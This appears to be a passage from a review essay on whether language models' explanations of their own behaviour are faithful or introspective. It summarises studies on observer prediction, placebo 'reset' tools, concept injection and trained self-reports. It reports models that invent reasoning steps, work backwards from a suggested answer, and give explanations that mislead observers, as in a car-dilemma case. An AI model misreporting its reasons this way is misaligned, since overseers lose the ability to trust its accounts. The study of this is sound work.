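The 200-evening method would probably not have detected the mistake about addition. As with the small networks that learned to add, correct answers don't show which method the model used, though errors might. Forgetting to carry the one gives 85, whereas a bad estimate of the sum's size could give either 85 or 105. The model correctly named the factors that determined its answer, the digits of the two numbers, but misdescribed how it combined them. An explanation can therefore predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the process behind it.

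Anthropic also found that the reasoning the model wrote out was only sometimes faithful to its internal computation. When it had to compute the square root of 0.64, its activations showed that it found the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to that answer.

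With this method, tracing a model's computation for a prompt of only tens of words took several hours of human work and captured only a fraction of that computation. The arithmetic case shows that such a mismatch can occur in a commercial model, but not how often it does.

### How much an explanation helps an observer

Hint tests are also limited in practice because they work only on models that follow misleading hints. As models improve, they follow them less often, so researchers have fewer cases to study. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

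They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. One model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another language model, acting as the observer, then sees a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and predicts the first model's answer. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five observers and measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provided:

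(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.1% with them. That improvement of 9.6 points is 35% of the 27.5 points possible.

We can apply the same measure to the heating assistant. The resident's brother knows nothing about its habits, so he predicts that the heating will come on every evening, and is right on 103 of the 200 evenings. If he believes the assistant's explanation, he predicts heating only on the cold evenings and is right on 105, a gain of about 2% of the possible improvement. If the assistant had said that electricity was cheap, he would have been right on 183, a gain of 82%.

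The scores in the study ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The highest-scoring models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions, after subtracting any right predictions that the explanations made wrong. These models were not the most capable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, well below the small Gemma model.

The scores also depend on the observer. Without explanations, the observers predicted too many changes. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, and reading the explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. The most accurate observer, Gemini 3 Flash, improved only from 79.4% to 84.2%, which is 23% of its possible improvement. A good observer therefore seems to gain less from explanations, because it can already guess more without them.

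Some explanations made the models' behaviour harder to predict. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the weakest model and 6% to 9% for the leading commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

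The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas of this kind, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. All four Gemma models scored below zero on the dilemmas, so an observer would have done better without their explanations.

These results are more favourable than those of the hint tests, partly because a model fails a hint test whenever it omits one particular influence, while Mayne and colleagues give credit for anything useful in its explanation. They also study ordinary cases, in which a model has no obvious incentive to misreport its reasons. Neither result shows how far the resident can trust an assistant that sounds considerate when it mentions her walk and mean when it mentions the bill.

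### A reset button that resets nothing

A model's report can also change when the facts it should depend on stay the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a program that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the models had to describe their current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

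The models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their internal state to a neutral baseline, but it only returned a message saying the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated", with a rating of 5, to "cautiously optimistic", with a rating of 3. The average reduction ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. None of the 200 attempts at the task succeeded.

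The models chose when to use the reset tool, so they might have used it when their ratings were about to fall anyway. Szeider compared it with a neutral tool that only checked the system's status, after which ratings fell by 0 to 0.57 points. The reset tool's description alone, paired with a more neutral message, produced about the same reduction as the full version. He also told the models to ignore such language and judge only by their progress. The effect persisted in Gemini and Grok, while Claude never used the tool under this instruction and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell.

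Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever fitted the description of the tool, without any relevant internal change. Or the description may have changed an internal state that they reported accurately, as a sugar pill can really reduce a patient's pain. His data don't show which is correct, but in either case the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going.

Szeider tested reports about a current state, not reasons for an action. The sugar pill defence wouldn't work for the heating assistant's explanation of an earlier action, because nothing it is told at five can change what caused the command at four. The developer could test the explanation by giving the assistant the same record twice, once after telling it that the household values comfort and once after telling it that they value saving money. If the assistant mentions the walk the first time and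 the tariff the second, at least one explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. Most of these tests change the input and compare the outputs. But a language model may give different answers to the same input, and a missing comma can change its decision. If researchers delete words, the model may rely on general knowledge, or respond to the oddness of the text instead of the missing information.

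These objections hold against a test that runs each case once and deletes words to see what happens, but better designs can deal with them. Repeating each case shows how much of the variation is random, which is why the heating test used 50 evenings for each combination. Mayne and colleagues also estimated how well an observer would do if they always knew a model's most likely answer. For two models, this observer would have achieved 78% and 91% of the possible improvement. The models' explanations produced only about 35%, and randomness can't explain most of that gap.

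Researchers can measure the effect of wording separately, as the developer could with his reworded calendar entries. If removing a comma from the forecast affects the heating as much as a change in price does, the test is still valid, and its result shows that the explanation omitted something important.

Tests can also avoid odd inputs. Mayne and colleagues took both cases in each pair from real records, and the heating test needs only ordinary forecasts and tariffs. Herrewijnen and colleagues set aside tests of whether explanations help an observer predict behaviour, so their argument doesn't directly address this design. They also accept that an explanation is unfaithful if it attributes the answer to features of the input that can be removed without changing the answer.

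They also worry that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. This matters most if the model has to explain before it acts. The heating assistant's developer could check by asking for an explanation on only half of the evenings. If the heating comes on equally often in both halves, asking probably made no difference.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions, as well as by whether they are faithful. But they agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If the resident believed the assistant's explanation and gave up her cold walks to save on heating, the assistant would still heat the house on most of the cheap evenings.

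## Whether a model's report comes from the cause it names

The developer could easily correct the heating assistant's explanation by adding a sentence to its manual, which the software puts into the model's input: "This assistant heats the house when electricity is cheap." When the resident asks why the heating is on, the assistant would then answer, "Because electricity was cheap." It would usually be right, because the price of electricity nearly always decides whether the heating comes on.

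A month later, he retrains the assistant to use the temperature instead and forgets to update the manual. The heating now comes on when the evening is cold, whatever the price, but the assistant still says that electricity was cheap. Its earlier answers were right only because the developer had written the right cause in the manual.

For this reason, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, count a faithful self-report as introspection only if it also depends causally on the process it describes. They call this dependence "grounding", a different concept from Harnad's symbol grounding. In 2025, Morris and Plunkett named the manual-reader's fault "causal bypassing". Counterfactual tests can't detect this fault while the manual is up to date, because the answer still predicts the heating correctly. Exposing it requires changing what controls the behaviour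 and checking whether the report changes too.

### A poem, a temperature and a thermometer

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This causal criterion doesn't require consciousness or a direct view of the model's own workings. They applied the criterion to two kinds of report by Google's Gemini models.

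In one case, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process. It claimed to have jotted down ideas, pictured the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how people describe writing poems, so the report fails their criterion.

The other case concerned the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. If the network gives token i a score of zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

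P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, the software picks the higher-scoring one 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% of the time at 1.5. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and judged the temperature low because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and judged the temperature high. Gemini wasn't always right, but they count its successes as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgment. They point out that this process fits interpretive accounts of human introspection.

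The manual-reading assistant fails this criterion. But an assistant that looks up its log seems to pass, since its actions affect the log, which affects its answer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that the criterion is therefore too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly reports that he has a fever, and his body caused the reading he relies on, but anyone else in the room could have found out about his fever the same way.

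### Knowing more than an onlooker

The man with the thermometer lacks what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. Song and colleagues use this idea to define introspection in AI as any process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge could get it with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation rules out comparison with the engineer who reads every activation.

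Song and colleagues repeated the temperature task with two OpenAI models and two newer Gemini models, at 21 settings from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting was, every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one. The researchers then had the models judge one another's sentences. A model judged its own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and none did better than chance.

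These results undermine the temperature example but tell us little about other internal states. If all the models are guessing, none can show an advantage. The software also applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can infer the temperature only from the resulting text. By contrast, a state representing that the resident will be cold would be among the network's activations, where later computation could use it.

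Binder and colleagues reported evidence of privileged access in 2024. They trained models to predict their own answers in hypothetical situations, and found that a model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same facts about those answers. Comșa and Shanahan describe the effect as small and limited to short tasks.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further difficulty that a model might report on itself better than another model can simply because it is more like itself. Similarly, the resident's twin sister, with no access to her mind, might guess better than her husband whether she would like the heating on, because the twins are alike. The paper tested models without any special training on their judgments about language. According to Atkinson and colleagues, similarity between models largely explained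 models' advantage in reporting on themselves.

### Planting a concept

A better test would use a state that nobody could guess from the text or from knowing similar models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created such states by putting a known concept into a model's activations, then asked whether the model detected it. He first published the experiments in October 2025.

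To plant the concept of bread, for example, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept. While the model was answering a different question, he added a multiple of v to its activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv.

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He used the same wording whether or not he had injected anything. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

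With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted concept in about 20% of trials. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. To check whether planting a concept made the model say yes to everything, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The planted concepts did not produce more yeses. Random lists of numbers also had less effect than concepts. Even when they were planted at a much greater strength, the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

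Suppose Lindsey plants a concept in half of the trials. At these rates, the model would be right about whether he had done so at least 60% of the time, while an observer who saw only the prompt would be right 50% of the time. When the model succeeds, its report is faithful and introspective, and it draws on information that this observer lacks. But the success rate is low and depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had noticed the concept. He stresses that the model usually fails, and that it may invent further details, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

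Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the resident's question, because he asked a model about something it had just done. He forced the model to reply with a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it said the word was an accident. When he planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the reply, it was more likely to claim it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. The answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text. But Lindsey had supplied both the word and the state, so the invented reason was no better than the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had rejected.

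### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent answers, Qwen detected a planted concept up to 54% of the time, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 32%. Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 trials without a planted concept for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

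When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had a vague impression of the concept Lederman and Mahowald had planted in their activations, they should tend to guess related words, such as "toast" or "flour" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection.

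Even a correct name is weak evidence of introspection, because planting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it in any context. A model that detects something odd and outputs the first word that comes up will therefore sometimes be right. *Latent Introspection* (2026) nevertheless argues that detection depends on the concept. In its tests, a Qwen model identified programming 99.7% of the time and truth 95.6% of the time, but these were also its most common guesses when the researchers had planted something else. It showed little or no ability to identify cats, bread or death. The result for love is better evidence. The model identified it only 38.9% of the time, but named it about eight times as often when it was planted as when it wasn't. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this kind of test doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from becoming more likely to mention it.

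*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) measures this tendency separately, using models that also process images. Gemma-3-27B noticed and named the planted concept in 34.7% of trials without claiming to see it in the picture, and gave three false alarms in 972 trials. Among the models that allowed the comparison, only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than the planting alone would explain. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the planted concepts and 9% of random disturbances, but it named the right concept only 3.3% of the time.

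The reports of noticing also need caution, because Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model sometimes said yes to absurd questions when a concept was planted. At one combination of layer and strength, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report a planted thought in another model as in itself. At some layers, but not all, it reported its own planted thoughts more often than it agreed to any of these other claims.

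Results also vary widely between concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a version of Gemma detected 500 planted concepts 38.2% of the time on average, but it detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It gave no false alarms in trials numbered from 1 to 10, yet the heading "Trial 30" reliably led it to falsely report apples. Macar, one of the paper's two lead authors, adds that models lack this ability after their initial training on text and acquire it during later training.

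A model may also deny that something affected it even though its activations contain information about the effect. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which Qwen and Llama denied noticing anything. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without a planted concept, but the last layers suppressed this signal.

These experiments give reasonable evidence that models can sometimes report the presence of an unusual internal state because it is there. This ability alone would not help the resident much. If she asked why the heating was on, the assistant could tell her that something had affected its internal state at four o'clock, but it might wrongly name an unrelated concept, such as an apple.

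In ordinary use, no one plants concepts in the assistant. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds only moderate overlap between the parts of a model that detect planted states and the parts that report signals arising in its own processing. The paper takes no position on whether untrained models have privileged access.

### A hundred characters with hidden preferences

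In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report what drives their choices. They trained language models to choose on behalf of fictional characters, each with different hidden preferences, and then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each consideration. The preferences were random, so a model couldn't answer correctly by assuming that everyone likes cheap, quiet hotels. They concluded that models can describe such preferences and that training improves this ability.

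Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau extended the experiment to find out what happens inside a model when its reports become accurate. They used 100 characters, among them Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines, and Prometheus, who chooses between hotels. Prometheus has a weight from −100 to 100 for each of five features: distance from the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. The value of a hotel to him is

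U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is his weight for feature i, xᵢ is the hotel's value for that feature, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the feature's range. If his weight for noise is −100, he prefers the quieter of two otherwise identical hotels. During training, the model sees pairs of hotels and learns which one he would choose, but it never sees the weights.

The researchers then estimated from the model's choices how heavily it weighed each feature. In separate sessions, they asked it to state these weights. It had no record of its earlier choices, so it couldn't infer the weights from them. To measure how well the model had learned the task, they correlated the estimated weights with the intended ones. To measure how faithful its reports were, they correlated its stated weights with the estimated ones.

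For much of its training, the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 acted on preferences that it couldn't state. At an early stage, it had already learned to choose well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By a later stage, its choices had improved slightly, to 0.92, and the correlation between its reports and its choices had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

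Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but did not become accurate reporters. Two of them ended up tending to report the opposite of their preferences, and the researchers can't fully explain why. The largest version of Gemma-4, a model from another family, reported accurately in some training runs, but in those runs its choices and reports improved together, without the delay.

### What a model can put into words

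Atkinson and colleagues removed the training's effects layer by layer to see what had changed between the two stages. They found that the information about preferences was five or six layers earlier in the faithful version. They hypothesize that the model already has ways of putting information into words, but can use them only on information available early enough in the calculation. A preference that enters later could still affect the choice between two hotels, but it would arrive too late for the model to report it.

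They tested this on a smaller, 40-layer model, which had reported poorly when they trained all of it. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more faithful. Training only the later layers did not help, so the improvement didn't come simply from changing fewer weights.

Something similar might explain why the heating assistant talked about walks. The tariff could affect the command at a late stage, where the mechanisms the model uses to describe things can't detect its influence. If asked for a reason, the model would have to rely on what people usually say.

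The delay was also much shorter when the model could reason in text before stating its weights, although Atkinson and colleagues tried this in only one training run. They don't explain the difference. The model might have imagined a few choices, seen which hotel it favoured and inferred the weights. That would be self-interpretation as Carruthers describes it, and it could be accurate without more direct access to the model's preferences.

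### The same parts for choosing and reporting

Accurate reports could still come from a separate store of information, like the assistant's manual. Atkinson and colleagues therefore compared the parts of a model that affect its choices with the parts that affect its reports. They added a small set of extra weights to each of the early and late versions of the 32-billion-weight model and trained each set on one new character. They kept 32 matched pairs. In each pair, both models had learned the same character from the same data and chose equally well by the researchers' standards, but only the one built on the late version reported faithfully.

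For each model, they estimated how much every part of the extra weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. This gives two lists of numbers, a and b, whose similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 if choosing and reporting rely on the same parts in the same proportions, and about 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

| | Models with unfaithful reports | Models with faithful reports |
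|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between choosing and reporting | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Layer that matters most for choosing | 49 | 38 |
| Layer that matters most for reporting | 38 | 38 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in similarity is 0.16 to 0.36. These scores are estimates of how much each part matters, so the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. To recover the same share of the training's effect, the unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones.

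This is fairly direct evidence that the faithful models' reports draw on what drives their choices. As a group, these models meet the introspective standard as well as the faithful one. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't show whether a particular model is introspecting. Some models reported accurately despite low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator". The term also fits the manual-reading assistant before its retraining.

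Every faithful model was also built on the late version and every unfaithful one on the early version, so the difference might reflect how long the underlying model had trained rather than the faithfulness of its reports. Another test avoids this problem by comparing characters within the early version, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. Similarity and faithfulness were still correlated there, but only weakly (0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375).

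### Stored facts or the model's own reasons

The experiment covers one narrow task, in which a preference is just five numbers. People's reasons are rarely that simple, and the heating assistant's may not be either. The preferences also belong to Prometheus and Gregor Samsa rather than to the model. A model might learn that Prometheus hates noise just as it learns that Paris is in France, then use what it learned about him both to choose his hotel and to answer questions about him.

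If so, the shared parts would still explain why the reports are accurate, but the model would be reporting what it knows about someone else. In the same way, if the resident knows that her husband likes the house at 21°C, she can use this both to set the thermostat for him and to tell a guest what he likes. But that knowledge doesn't explain why she turned up the heating on a particular evening, because she may have done it when she was cold herself.

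Separate sessions prevent the model from reading its past choices, but they also mean that its report can't come from the process that produced any one of them. At best, the report comes from a lasting preference that affects all of them. An assistant with this ability could correctly tell the resident that it gives a lot of weight to her comfort, but it would probably give the same answer if a software error had turned on the heating that Tuesday.

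The study doesn't test privileged access either, because the researchers didn't compare the model's accuracy with an outside observer's. Such an observer could estimate the model's weights after seeing enough of its choices, as the researchers did.

### When behaviour changes and the training examples don't

The manual-reading assistant failed because its report stayed the same when its behaviour changed. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model learns to explain itself from descriptions that go out of date in *Introspective Coupling*. They measured how removing a hint changed an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model's answers to test questions. Then they trained the model to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", taking the correct answers from its original behaviour. They also penalised changes in its ordinary answers, but its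 behaviour still drifted somewhat.

The original descriptions were now out of date. The model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its earlier behaviour, the opposite of what we would expect if it had merely learned to repeat those descriptions. Where the two behaviours conflicted, the explanations agreed with the current one 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct in personal disputes, and 63% in one about refusing requests. Without the penalty on changes in behaviour, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

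Guo and colleagues tested whether the model's behaviour and explanation had a common cause by copying activations from one question into another and measuring how far its answer and explanation shifted. The two shifts correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty. So the explanations meet the faithful standard fairly well, and there is good evidence that they meet the introspective one.

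It is less clear why this happens. When the researchers replaced some of the training descriptions with random wrong ones, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% of the descriptions matched the model's current behaviour. But it also appeared when they used descriptions of a Llama model, which matched those of the original Qwen model only 53% of the time. With the Llama descriptions, the accuracy of the explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still fitted the trained model better than either of the originals. The share of correct descriptions therefore can't fully explain the effect, and it may matter whether the wrong ones are random or describe some other consistent behaviour.

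Guo and colleagues also taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without teaching it to explain them. The model then correctly described the effect of a hint on its answers 90.5% of the time, while a version that had never seen the questions predicted the effect only at chance level. Guo and colleagues regard their results as evidence for a form of privileged access, but this comparison is unfair because the other version had no way of knowing the arbitrary answers. A fairer comparison would use a different model that had learned the same answers.

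The model could also have found its explanations by working out what it would answer without the hint, since the request for an explanation includes the original question. The heating assistant could similarly rerun its four o'clock calculation without the walk and see whether the heating still comes on. This method would be a good way to find out what the assistant tends to do, and it would still work after the developer retrained the assistant. But the assistant would not be remembering what happened at four, and the rerun might not reveal a chance event or fault that affected the original command. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models are aware of their own thinking, and they trained and tested each model on only one kind of task.

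None of these experiments tests whether an explanation is binding. In introspective coupling, the explanation follows the behaviour, but a binding explanation would also have to affect what the model does next.
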